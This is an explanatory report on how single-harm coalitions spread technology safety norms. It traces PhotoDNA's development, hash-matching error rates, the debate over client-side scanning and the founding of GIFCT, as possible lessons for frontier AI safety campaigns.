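# How single-harm advocacy coalitions have shaped technology safety norms

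## What a single-harm coalition is and how a practice becomes a norm

A single-harm coalition is an alliance of campaigners, companies or officials that forms to reduce one named harm. Examples of such harms are the circulation of images or videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the sale of dangerous DNA to someone who wants to build a virus. Since 2009, such coalitions have several times led competing technology companies to adopt the same safeguard. This section draws on six cases to show how and to what extent this happens, which concern CSAM, terrorist videos, sexual images shared without the consent of the person in them, CSAM made with generative AI, chatbots in conversation with suicidal teenagers, and orders for synthetic DNA.

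The cases are relevant to a newer campaign about frontier AI risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse or loss of human control. Its campaigners also want rival companies to adopt common safeguards. But the harms that concern them take many forms, and the worst have not happened yet, so nobody can speak as a victim of them. How much can these campaigners take from the single-harm model, and what does the model leave out?

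### Who takes part

These coalitions involve four kinds of actor. Outside campaigners are the charities, bereaved parents, survivors and researchers who publicise a harm and demand that companies act on it. Industry consortia are set up and largely run by companies. *The Informal Future of Digital Governance* (Gorwa, 2025) describes them as voluntary organisations, often with a single concern such as child safety or violent extremism, through which companies trade expertise and increasingly build shared technical systems. Perhaps the best known is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Clearing houses keep a shared list or receive reports for a whole industry, as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does for CSAM. Governments can pass laws or threaten to. These roles overlap. GIFCT, for example, is a consortium that also keeps a shared list.

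Campaigning groups, companies and states each lack something needed to regulate an industry alone. In *The platform governance triangle*, Gorwa (2019) takes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal the idea that regulation requires independence, representativeness, expertise and the operational capacity to carry out rules. Campaigning groups can be both independent and representative, but they cannot change a company's code. Companies have the expertise and capacity, but their profit motive makes them poor judges of their own conduct. States can punish companies but depend on company managers to carry out their demands. According to Gorwa, researchers in this field generally accept that schemes dominated by one class of actor rarely bring meaningful reform.

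In some of the six cases, much of the pressure on companies came from officials who threatened legislation. Citron (2018) argues in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* that the dominant platforms rewrote their rules on extremist content, and announced a shared database of banned material, to stave off European regulation rather than to satisfy advocates or advertisers. But Citron, a law professor who has advised Twitter and Facebook, also reports that platforms banned threats, stalking and non-consensual pornography after long discussions with advocacy groups. Platforms seem to have changed some rules because they were persuaded and others because they were threatened with regulation, so one has to determine case by case who moved the companies.

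Gorwa takes a similar view of the voluntary codes that the European Commission negotiates with platforms. The codes are not legally binding, but the prospect of legislation often pushes companies to sign them. Unlike Citron, he adds that companies would not have signed unless they expected to benefit, and they do, because they help write the rules and avoid the penalties that come with a statute.

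### What counts as a norm

In an industry, a norm is a practice that companies expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. This adapts the definition Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) use for states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*: "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm differs from a habit in that people feel they ought to comply. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States, which kept using land mines in Korea in the 1990s but felt compelled to explain why. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, a firm that does not use a tool and feels it has to make excuses should be better evidence of a norm than the number of firms that use the tool.

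A principle is the loosest form a norm can take. In the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, civil-society groups and researchers set out how platforms should notify users of removals and hear their appeals, but only the platforms could put this into practice. A shared tool goes further because installing it changes what a company's systems do.

A norm can also become a condition of membership. The Global Network Initiative helps companies handle government demands to remove content or hand over user data. Its members accept independent audits, and its board can open a 120-day special review of a member that appears to fall short. Gorwa thinks the initiative helped make transparency reports common. Google began publishing figures on government removal requests in 2010, and Facebook did so after joining the initiative in 2013. The practice is now close to standard.

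The strictest norms are statutes and the codes that regulators issue under them. For example, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has decided that its codes of practice on illegal content will recommend that certain services use a matching tool to detect intimate images shared without consent (*Statement*, 2026).

Many of the practices in the six cases began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no regulator enforces as such. These commitments can be a first step towards law, but they can also block it. Gorwa cites work by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggesting that when firms make voluntary environmental commitments, support for regulation falls among activists and legislators as well as the general public.

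### Two accounts of how norms spread

Political scientists have long asked how a demand from a few activists, such as votes for women, becomes something governments take for granted. Two accounts from 1998 make predictions that can be compared with the six cases.

Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's *Introduction* to later work on transnational advocacy calls *Activists beyond Borders*, by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, a foundational reference point. Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns across borders do best with two kinds of issue: legal equality of opportunity, and bodily harm to vulnerable or "innocent" people, especially where a short chain of causes links someone's act to the injury. Bodily harm matters more for technology. A short chain makes it clear who is responsible and what they should stop doing.

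Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this explains why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, with many of the same organisers, failed. It might also explain why norms against smoking and drinking gained force once people learned about second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome. Bystanders were more persuasive victims than adults who had chosen to smoke.

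Richard Price, whose work Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, disputed that the nature of the harm decides whether a practice is prohibited. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet they alone attracted such a prohibition. He thought it mattered that states had already outlawed poison, which gave campaigners an existing norm to build on. Campaigners also work to make a harm look simple. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while the practice was called "female circumcision". This complicates any test of Keck and Sikkink's prediction, because the chain of responsibility is bound to look short after a campaign has won. A fair test has to judge the chain's length from the facts of the harm, not from the campaign's success.

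The second account, by Finnemore and Sikkink, divides the development of a norm into three stages. In the first, committed individuals and organisations, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. Once enough states have done so, the second stage begins, a "cascade" in which other states follow quickly, even without domestic pressure. They do so to look legitimate, to conform, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. In the last stage, people stop debating the norm, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

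Women's suffrage is the clearest numerical example. Twenty states granted women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. Some forty-eight more followed over the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and that some states count for more than others. A "critical" state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, such as a producer of land mines in the case of a mine ban. Not every critical state has to agree, and the mine ban spread even though the United States refused to sign. Many norms never reach a tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or can predict where it will.

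This account is about states, and companies differ from states in ways that affect its predictions. A third of the companies in an industry may carry almost none of its traffic, so the idea of a critical adopter probably applies to companies better than the one-third figure does. Which companies are critical depends on the harm. If most of the harmful material passes through a few large platforms, adoption by those platforms is enough to make a real difference, but if a wrongdoer needs only one careless supplier, every supplier is critical. Companies may also be threatened with legislation, and a burst of adoptions looks much the same whether they are copying one another or responding to the same threat. One can tell the two apart by checking whether companies that the threat did not reach also adopted the practice.

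### Hashes, lists and thresholds

Three of the six cases (CSAM, terrorist content and intimate images) all rely on hashing. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Farid, in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), distinguishes two kinds of hash.

An ordinary hash, which Farid calls a hard hash, changes completely when anything in the file changes. Making a capital letter lowercase in "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing", for example, produces an entirely different code. Two different files will therefore almost never produce a false match, but anyone can defeat the check by altering a single pixel. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly alters a picture. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft first deployed in 2009, is a perceptual hash.

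Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains a simple way to compute a perceptual hash. A program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a grid. For each square, it writes 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 if it is darker. The resulting string of digits is the hash. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their hashes differ.

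Suppose, as an invented example, that a grid of three squares by three gives a banned photograph the hash 110 100 100, and that a clearing house puts this on its list. Users then upload three pictures:

| Uploaded picture | Hash | Positions that differ from the listed hash |
|---|---|---|
| The banned photograph with a small logo in one corner | 110 100 101 | 1 |
| An innocent holiday photograph with similar light and shade | 110 110 000 | 2 |
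| The banned photograph, heavily cropped | 111 000 110 | 3 |

The platform has to set a match threshold, the largest number of differences two pictures can have and still count as a match. No threshold gets all three pictures right. At zero, the platform misses both altered copies. At one, it catches the copy with the logo and doesn't flag the holiday photograph, but it misses the cropped copy. Catching the cropped copy requires a threshold of at least three, which also flags the holiday photograph.

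Real hashes are much longer than nine digits (PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, has 256), so such accidents are far rarer, but the trade-off remains and matters more at scale. Farid considers even one false match in 10,000 untenable for a large platform. At that rate, every billion uploads would produce 100,000 wrong matches.

The choice of threshold is thus partly a policy decision. A company may accept more false matches when searching for CSAM than when searching for legal adult pornography, and it can have people check the results. In its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, Ofcom asks providers deciding how much to check to consider whether they have set the matching to catch as many copies as possible and whether anyone has verified the hashes on the list.

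Matching finds only known content, meaning content whose hash is already on a list. It will not find a new photograph, whatever threshold is set. Finding new content takes a human moderator, a user's report or a different kind of software, such as a classifier trained to recognise what a picture shows, which a perceptual hash cannot do. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may.

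What the software flags then depends on the list. According to Ofcom, a common arrangement is a joint database that many companies can query but only a few trusted bodies can edit. Outsiders can seldom audit it because they would need the original files, which in the case of CSAM are a crime to possess. The matching software works the same way whatever the pictures show, so a tool built for one harm is easy to turn against a second. This leads to a standing objection about scope growth, the spread of a safeguard from the harm it was built for to other content or uses. Citron calls the version that worries her "censorship creep", in which newsworthy footage and political criticism disappear along with beheading videos. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* describes hash databases as becoming a staple of industry practice,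 and identifies new risks to free expression, privacy and due process as governments press platforms to act faster and more broadly.

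## Child abuse images and PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA is a program that recognises copies of known CSAM when someone uploads them. Microsoft built it in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, and most large platforms now use it. It is the oldest safeguard in the six cases and was the easiest to argue for, since the victims are children and nobody defends the material. Even so, companies took about six years to produce a common tool, and some took much longer to adopt it.

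### How the tool came about

According to Farid's *Protecting Children Online*, NCMEC thought in the mid-1990s that the CSAM problem was on its way to being solved. The internet then revived the trade. In 2003 US Attorney General John Ashcroft convened executives of the largest technology firms and asked them to propose a way to clear CSAM from their networks. Microsoft, Google, AOL, Earthlink, Yahoo and others formed the Technology Coalition, now the Tech Coalition. Most accounts date its founding to 2006, but Farid's *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM* gives 2003. By 2008 the coalition had not agreed on any tool. In *Facebook chooses Farid's photo-recognition tool*, a 2011 report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, Farid recalls that the members met once or twice a week for a few years and did "absolutely nothing".

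The companies said at the time that the problem was too hard. They were thinking of a program that could decide whether a picture showed a child, whether it was sexual, and whether the child was under age. In a 2021 podcast interview with Fairbrother, in *Digital Crime Scenes*, Farid agreed that no program of the early 2000s could have done this. Microsoft (2009) added a narrower technical reason when it announced PhotoDNA. The hashing methods that companies had explored earlier failed once someone resized an image, and many services automatically resize every picture a user posts. Neither reason explains why the companies went on for years with a task they considered impossible.

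Farid (2019) gave Congress a less charitable explanation for the inaction, saying companies feared that if they showed they could remove CSAM efficiently, they would have no excuse for leaving other abuses alone. He also points out that companies funded by advertising want as many users as possible for as long as possible, which often conflicts with moderation. Farid is guessing at other people's motives, and he helped to build the tool that ended the delay. But YouTube's behaviour supports his explanation. In 2007, under threat of copyright lawsuits, it deployed Content ID, which matches uploaded video and audio against files that rights holders supply. At least one large company could therefore recognise altered copies when enough money was at stake. The companies had probably set themselves an impossible task and had little reason to look for an easier one.

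In early 2008, Microsoft invited Farid to a meeting in Washington. Ernie Allen, then head of NCMEC, mentioned there that the centre held millions of images its staff had already examined, and that the same images kept circulating for years. Farid suggested looking only for copies of those images, an easier task because a computer would no longer have to judge what a picture showed.

NCMEC limited the first list to explicit pictures of children under 12, and three people had checked each one. This left little room for argument, because no company had to defend removing a borderline photograph or explain to users why it had misjudged someone's age.

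Microsoft gave PhotoDNA to NCMEC in December 2009, and NCMEC offered it to other companies for free. Microsoft used it on its search engine Bing, its storage service SkyDrive and its email service Hotmail. In May 2011 Facebook became the first outside company to adopt it. Doerr wrote the same day, in *Facebook Fights Child Exploitation with Microsoft Technology*, that Microsoft hoped others would follow. Farid dates Twitter's adoption to 2011 and Google's to 2016.

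Facebook was a critical adopter in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. In 2020 its services accounted for more than 20 million of the roughly 21 million reports that NCMEC received. For smaller firms, cost mattered more than Facebook's example. The original version of PhotoDNA took money and expertise to install, so Microsoft later offered a free version that ran on Microsoft's servers. More than 70 companies and organisations were using PhotoDNA at that time, and by 2023 the European Commission counted over 150.

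### How PhotoDNA compares two pictures

Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from what its makers have disclosed:

1. The program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 pixels by 26.
2. It divides the result into 36 blocks, in six rows of six. Each block measures six pixels by six and overlaps its neighbours by two.
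3. In each block it measures gradients, meaning how sharply the brightness changes from one pixel to the next. It adds up the increases and the decreases separately, once across the block and once down it. This gives four numbers, each between 0 and 255.
4. The four numbers from each of the 36 blocks, 144 in all, form the hash.
5. To compare two hashes, the program subtracts each number in one from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is the distance between the two pictures.
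6. If the distance is below a threshold that the user of the software has chosen, the pictures match.

Gradients mark the edges in an image, and edges survive a change of colour or file format better than the colours do. Suppose someone saves a listed photograph at lower quality and each of the 144 numbers shifts by 10. The squared differences add up to 14,400, and the distance is the square root of that sum, 120. If each number shifts by 15 instead, the distance is 180. With a threshold of 150, the program would flag the first copy and miss the second.

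PhotoDNA seems to have no official threshold for how much two hashes can differ and still count as a match. Steinebach tested several on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 150, the program recognised about 99 per cent of the compressed or resized copies, and no two different photographs matched. It did much worse with more heavily altered copies. He considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise but warns that a service checking billions of pictures may have to use a lower one and so miss more copies.

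### One error in 50 billion

Farid gives PhotoDNA an expected error rate of about one in 50 billion, a figure others have often repeated. Its meaning depends on whether the rate is per image or per comparison. A platform compares each upload with every hash on its list, so a single image can involve a million comparisons.

| What "one in 50 billion" counts | Calculation for a billion uploads a day | False matches |
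|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 billion ÷ 50 billion = 0.02 a day | One every 50 days |
| Comparisons, with a million hashes on the list | 1 billion × 1 million ÷ 50 billion | 20,000 a day |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, quote the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008. PhotoDNA was to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion, recognise at least 99 per cent of CSAM, and take less than two milliseconds per image. The one-in-50-billion figure thus began as a target, and the wording suggests that it applied to each image. By 2023 the European Commission was describing it as an estimate "based on testing", but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no published account of how anyone had tested it. NCMEC has reportedly claimed a rate under one in a trillion, though Steinebach suspects that this figure mixes measurement with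 mathematical assumptions.

The evidence fits the second reading better. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with one another, about 20 billion pairs in all. One pair of different photographs matched at a threshold of 150, and 32 pairs, or about one in 600 million, matched at 175. The rate at 150 is of the same order as one in 50 billion. But at that rate, about one face in 20,000 would wrongly match a list of a million hashes, which is not far from the one in 10,000 that Farid himself calls untenable.

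Faces are a hard case, however, because frontal portraits resemble one another far more than the usual mix of images of meals, pets and screenshots. In 2011 Farid said that Microsoft had scanned a billion images without a false match. Fairbrother puts the original list at about 80,000 hashes. If Microsoft was using a list of that size, an error rate of one in 50 billion comparisons would have produced about 1,600 false matches, so the true rate for ordinary pictures must have been lower. But a billion images without a false match don't establish the per-image figure, because statistically they rule out little more than error rates above one in 330 million.

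So the claim is about images, and nobody has published evidence that PhotoDNA meets it. How many false matches a large platform gets depends on its matching threshold, its hash list and what its users upload. Company figures suggest that the number is manageable. In 2024, Microsoft scanned more than 9.6 billion items on its messaging and email services, identified over 26,000 as CSAM and later reversed its decision on 22. In the same year, Google's hash matching, which may not use PhotoDNA, flagged 1,834 items on its services covered by EU reporting rules, and reviewers rejected ten. If there were thousands of false matches every day, reviewers would be rejecting far more than that.

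Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel go too far when they compare error rates of up to 16 per cent with the 2008 target. That percentage is the share of faces that would match at least one other in a collection of 100 million, and CSAM lists are much shorter. The list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had a little over a million image hashes in 2021. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's finding about missed copies is more damaging. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA failed to match 24 per cent of the pairs that a person would call the same picture, but the target allowed only 1 per cent. Steinebach got a better result using copies he had made himself with mild, controlled edits.

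### A duty to report but not to search

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires a company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC, and states that the company does not have to search for it. As Farid told Fairbrother, companies have always used PhotoDNA voluntarily, to enforce their own terms of service.

Congress has a constitutional reason to keep companies' searches for child abuse images voluntary. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and the police usually need a warrant. It does not bind a private company that searches its own servers for its own purposes, and prosecutors can use what the company finds. If a statute compelled the search, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government. Defendants could then ask the court to throw out the evidence, and some offenders could go free.

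Courts have closely examined how companies' reports reach the police. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as a governmental body or agent. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another held that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported based on a hash match, because no Google employee had viewed them. According to Farid, some companies chose from the start to send matches to NCMEC without viewing them, because they trusted the technology and preferred to leave the checking to experts. The Wilson ruling gives those companies a reason to view matches before reporting them.

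Prosecutors and companies therefore both have an interest in keeping the search voluntary. Officials who want American companies to scan can shame them, fine them for failing to report or expose them to lawsuits. Threatening a general order to search is less effective than it is elsewhere, because such an order might defeat its own purpose.

### What the totals count

NCMEC received 31.9 million reports in 2022, 35.9 million in 2023 and 19.9 million in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the IWF assessed 451,210 reports that year, confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to CSAM, and added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list.

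Reports to NCMEC fell by almost half in 2024, but this does not mean that abuse fell by as much. NCMEC attributes the drop partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message, and stopped searching for abuse images. The European figures support this explanation. Between 2023 and 2024, reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 to 344,000, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose from 352,000 to 394,000. If less material had been circulating, one would expect reports from both groups to fall.

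Increases are also hard to interpret. Reports to NCMEC rose from slightly more than 100,000 in 2010 to over 20 million in 2020, and NCMEC considers the spread of tools like PhotoDNA a major cause. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*, from the international network of hotlines, shows suspected items more than quadrupling in a year, from 1.06 million to 4.78 million. But Bulgaria alone processed 72 per cent of the 2025 total, so one busy hotline can change the global figure.

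Countries count rescued children in different ways, so their totals are hard to compare. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from NCMEC's reports. Finland received 13,954 and identified 1,045 children, but its figure covers every case its police labelled as online abuse. Germany's 19,344 children include victims whose cases had nothing to do with the internet.

Farid would reject this test. He says that PhotoDNA was meant to spare victims the knowledge that strangers were still sharing pictures of their abuse, and never to put people in prison. Judging it by that aim would require knowing how often people still see the known images, but a report shows only that a company found one.

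The Tech Coalition mostly measures its members' efforts. It now has 60 members, and 57 of them answered its latest survey. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* counts 317 "mileposts", or steps that members took to improve child safety, up from 122 the year before. The Coalition concedes that the best safeguards are hard to measure because they prevent abuse before it happens. Of the 57 companies, 37 use PhotoDNA, which is still the most common tool for matching images, though many use others alongside it. This is good evidence that matching has become a norm among companies that chose to join a child-safety group, but weaker evidence about companies that didn't join.

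Video matching took longer to establish. As soon as PhotoDNA was released, Farid urged the industry to agree on a standard for video, and in 2021 he was still complaining that it had none. By 2025, 13 of the surveyed members still had no way of matching videos. The others used several incompatible kinds of hash, so a list made for one kind did not work with another. The coalition, NCMEC, Google, Meta and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn have since re-hashed more than 784,000 known videos so that companies with different systems can search for the same material.

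### New images, innocent parents and overloaded police

Matching cannot find an image that nobody has listed, and most images are new. *Rethinking the detection of child sexual abuse imagery on the internet* reports that 84 per cent of images and 91 per cent of videos were reported only once, and calls traditional hash lists ineffective for that reason. Yet Farid attributes more than 95 per cent of the 18.4 million reports in 2018 to PhotoDNA. These claims can both be true, because a hash list can catch most of the traffic while missing most of the images. For example, if 84 of 100 images turn up once each and the other 16 turn up 100 times each, there are 1,684 sightings, and in 94 per cent of them the image has turned up before.

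Farid adds that people who trade in CSAM tend to own hundreds or thousands of pictures. One known image can justify a warrant for the rest, and investigators can then add the new ones to the list of known images. This works well against collectors, but it doesn't help a child whose abuser shares only pictures he has just taken, and it doesn't help with new AI-generated images.

Companies are therefore adding classifiers. In 2022, 13 Tech Coalition members used them on images; by 2025, 41 did, more than used PhotoDNA. CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* reports European Commission figures for a classifier made by Thorn, which found 80 per cent of the CSAM in the data when set so that 99.9 per cent of what it flagged was CSAM.

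Performance like that may not carry over to a real service, where CSAM is extremely rare. If half the pictures in the test were CSAM, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 8 in every 10,000 innocent pictures to reach those two percentages. At the same rates, if 10,000 of a billion messages contained CSAM, it would find 8,000 of them but also flag about 800,000 innocent ones, so only one flag in a hundred would be right. A different mix of test pictures would change these numbers, but the problem remains whenever CSAM is much rarer in use than in testing. Yubo, a social app for young people, reports that moderators took no action on 13 per cent of the cases its software flagged in 2024 as new CSAM or grooming, compared with about half a per cent for Google's hash matching.

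This distinction matters in the best-known case of a parent wrongly accused. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Google had flagged a father who photographed his naked toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. A classifier had flagged the photograph, which was new and so could not have been on any list. The case is a strong argument against automated judgement of family photographs but a weaker one against PhotoDNA.

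Defenders reply that a person always checks before the police contact anyone. That check protects people from arrest better than it protects them from losing an account, along with years of email and photographs. Meta restored about 1,800 of the 1.5 million items it acted on in the EU in 2024, an error rate of 0.12 per cent. But this rate counts only successful appeals, so the true rate could be higher.

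The two sides also lack a shared standard for how much error is tolerable. *Commissioner Johansson cannot be trusted with the EU’s proposed CSA Regulation*, from the European digital-rights network EDRi, objects that even 99.99 per cent precision is too low when people exchange an estimated 4.5 billion images on WhatsApp. But precision is the share of flagged items that are really CSAM, so at 99.99 per cent, one flag in 10,000 would be wrong, however many pictures people sent. The objection would be sound if the tool misjudged one in every 10,000 pictures it scanned, which would mean 450,000 mistakes across those images. On the other side, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* complains that critics leave "acceptable" undefined and seem to mean zero errors.

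Farid predicted in 2011 that PhotoDNA would swamp the police, who already had more reports than they could investigate. He was right, because PhotoDNA let companies find CSAM easily while investigating it became no easier for the police. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports that its police had set aside, some of them dating from 2018. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Part of the gap exists because several reports can concern the same user, and some describe nothing illegal under the receiving country's law. Companies can help by sending fewer, more detailed reports. In the Tech Coalition's survey, 39 members said that they now send extra details to help investigators decide what to pursue.

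### Private and encrypted messages

PhotoDNA works only on unencrypted images. A company that offers end-to-end encryption cannot access these on its servers, so the scan has to run on the user's device, before the image is encrypted or after it is decrypted. This method, called client-side scanning, has met far more resistance than scanning on a company's servers did.

Apple proposed a system for detecting CSAM on iPhones in August 2021. The company had long been, in Farid's words, one of the "most stubborn" on CSAM. The phone would compute a hash for each photograph being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and check it against a list of hashes of known CSAM. Apple would learn nothing until an account reached about 30 matches. Its staff could then look at those pictures and report the user to NCMEC. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one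 in a trillion per year.

Farid thought a threshold of 30 "preposterously high", since one picture is already a crime. He guessed that Apple's hash, NeuralHash, made a mistake between once in a billion and once in 100 billion times, and at that rate staff could review every match. Later tests suggest that Apple was right to be cautious. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate from their work on celebrity faces that NeuralHash would wrongly match about 0.06 per cent of ordinary face photographs when comparing them against a million others. Someone with 10,000 such photographs would have about six false matches, enough to trigger a review under Farid's rule but not under Apple's. Apple has reproduced their results.

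Privacy groups objected to Apple's plan because the phone would inspect its owner's pictures, and they feared governments would demand additions to the list of images it searched for. Most of the opposition, like theirs, had little to do with error rates. The head of WhatsApp said his service would never use such a system. Farid called this hypocrisy, because WhatsApp already checks links on the user's phone for spam and malware. His comparison has a weakness, because a malware warning goes to the user it protects, while a CSAM match goes to the company and then to the authorities. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

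Farid suspects that Apple acted because it saw legislation coming in Washington, London and Brussels. If he is right, we can learn little from the case about whether companies copy one another. But by 2021 the norm had spread far enough that even a company that sold itself on privacy felt it had to address CSAM. Users and campaigners who had tolerated scanning on servers, however, would not accept it on their phones.

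EU privacy rules restrict what providers may do with the content of messages, so voluntary scanning needs an exemption. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and in 2024 extended it to April 2026. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation. According to *End-to-End Encryption and the EU's new proposed CSAM Regulation* (ekr, 2022), hosting and messaging services would have to assess the risk that people use them for child sexual abuse and take steps to reduce it. Authorities could also issue "detection orders" compelling a service to search.

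Much of the argument has been over whether such a system would stay limited to CSAM. Child Safety in Europe's *Fact check Top 9 claims made on the Regulation to fight CSA* (2023) maintains that the tools find only CSAM, and that searching for anything else would require designing entirely different ones. This is wrong for hash matching. Steinebach points out that replacing the hash list is enough to turn PhotoDNA to another purpose, and companies have adapted hash matching to terrorist videos and intimate images. The group's point that public authorities would have to approve each use is stronger, though a later government could change that legal safeguard. EDRi (2023) argues that the temptation to expand scanning already exists, because Spain, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, saw the regulation as a route to encrypted messages in general.

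Farid dismisses the slippery-slope argument. He said in 2021 that PhotoDNA had been running for over ten years and none of the predicted disasters had happened. That is a reasonable point about the censorship of political dissent in democracies. But it is hard to reconcile with his own account of the years before 2008, when companies held back because they expected success with CSAM to bring demands that they deal with terrorism, drugs and misinformation too. He and the privacy groups agree that one safeguard creates pressure for the next, but they disagree about whether that is bad.

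Users and critics of client-side scanning also worry about attacks on the software. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* notes that people can alter harmful images to escape detection, or harmless ones to trigger it. Putting the software on every phone gives attackers more opportunity to study it.

In a 2025 submission to German legislators, Microsoft, which gave PhotoDNA away, opposed allowing detection only by order, arguing that this would restrict what companies could do on their own initiative. It backed Poland's January 2025 compromise, which would let voluntary scanning continue and make the exemption permanent. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a similar position, without compulsory detection. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which wanted to limit detection orders to suspects and exclude encrypted messages.

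## Terrorist content and the shared database of GIFCT

In December 2016, seven years after PhotoDNA, four large companies announced a second shared hash list, this time of terrorist images and videos. GIFCT, the nonprofit that now runs it, grew out of that list. Matching works much as it does for CSAM, but the harm is far harder to define. An execution video by the Islamic State group (ISIS) may be propaganda when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does. Unlike with CSAM, most of the pressure came from governments, and little from victims and charities.

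### How governments brought the companies together

Between 2014 and 2017 ISIS recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook and other public platforms. Chowdhury Fink and Saltman (2025), in *Fighting Terror with Tech*, cite an estimate that ISIS had attracted 30,000 fighters from more than 85 countries by the end of 2015. Both help to run GIFCT, so theirs is an insiders' history, but they openly acknowledge the pressure from governments and international bodies. In December 2015 the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum to reduce access to terrorist content. The forum, a UN counter-terrorism body and several governments called in companies to explain how they found and removed such material. The companies' representatives began to exchange information during the coffee breaks.

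Technology companies had a practical reason to cooperate. A recruiter might meet someone on a large open platform and quickly move the conversation to a smaller one, so no single company saw the whole exchange.

The technical idea came from outside the companies. In June 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against extremist groups, proposed detecting extremist material the way PhotoDNA detected CSAM. Farid had developed a tool called eGLYPH that could match video and audio as well as pictures. They also wanted a national office, modelled on NCMEC, to keep the list of known extremist material, so an outside body would have decided what belonged on it.

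The companies adopted hashing but not the proposed office. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced their own database in December 2016 and founded GIFCT as a voluntary consortium in June 2017. By the end of 2017, the database held 40,000 hashes and seven more companies had joined it. Unlike the first PhotoDNA list, the terrorist list covered content that the companies themselves had judged to be terrorist, and most of the later criticism of GIFCT stems from this choice.

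The timing fits Citron's reading that the companies built the database to stave off European regulation. If that was the aim, it worked for only a few years. An EU regulation that took effect in June 2022 gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders it. It doesn't require them to use a shared hash list, which is still voluntary.

### What changed after Christchurch

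On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook reported removing 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, so about 300,000 got past the filter before Facebook removed them. YouTube reported a new upload every second just after the shooting.

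Until then, GIFCT's database had accepted only material from groups and people on a UN Security Council sanctions list, which covers Al-Qaeda and ISIS. The killer belonged to neither group, but GIFCT made an exception for the video. People kept editing it, and within 48 hours the database held more than 800 visually distinct versions.

Two months later Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched the Christchurch Call. Governments and companies that join it promise to work towards eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. The commitment is voluntary, and the United States did not join until 2021 because of concerns about free speech. GIFCT's members agreed a nine-point plan of action alongside the Call.

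That September, Ardern and Macron appeared with the founding companies at the United Nations to announce that GIFCT would become an independent organisation, which it did in 2020. Chowdhury Fink and Saltman explain that the consortium had grown too large for four companies to manage, and that applicants should not have to be assessed by their competitors. GIFCT got its own staff, membership criteria and an annual transparency report. The founders' representatives became its Operating Board, so the four companies together still controlled the organisation, though no single one did. They also set up an Independent Advisory Committee of officials and outside experts to guide them.

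### The path of one hash

Suppose a user posts an ISIS execution video on a platform run by company A, and a moderator there identifies it as terrorist content. Company A computes a hash of the video and labels it by type. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the hash goes into the database. The video and all information about the user stay with company A.

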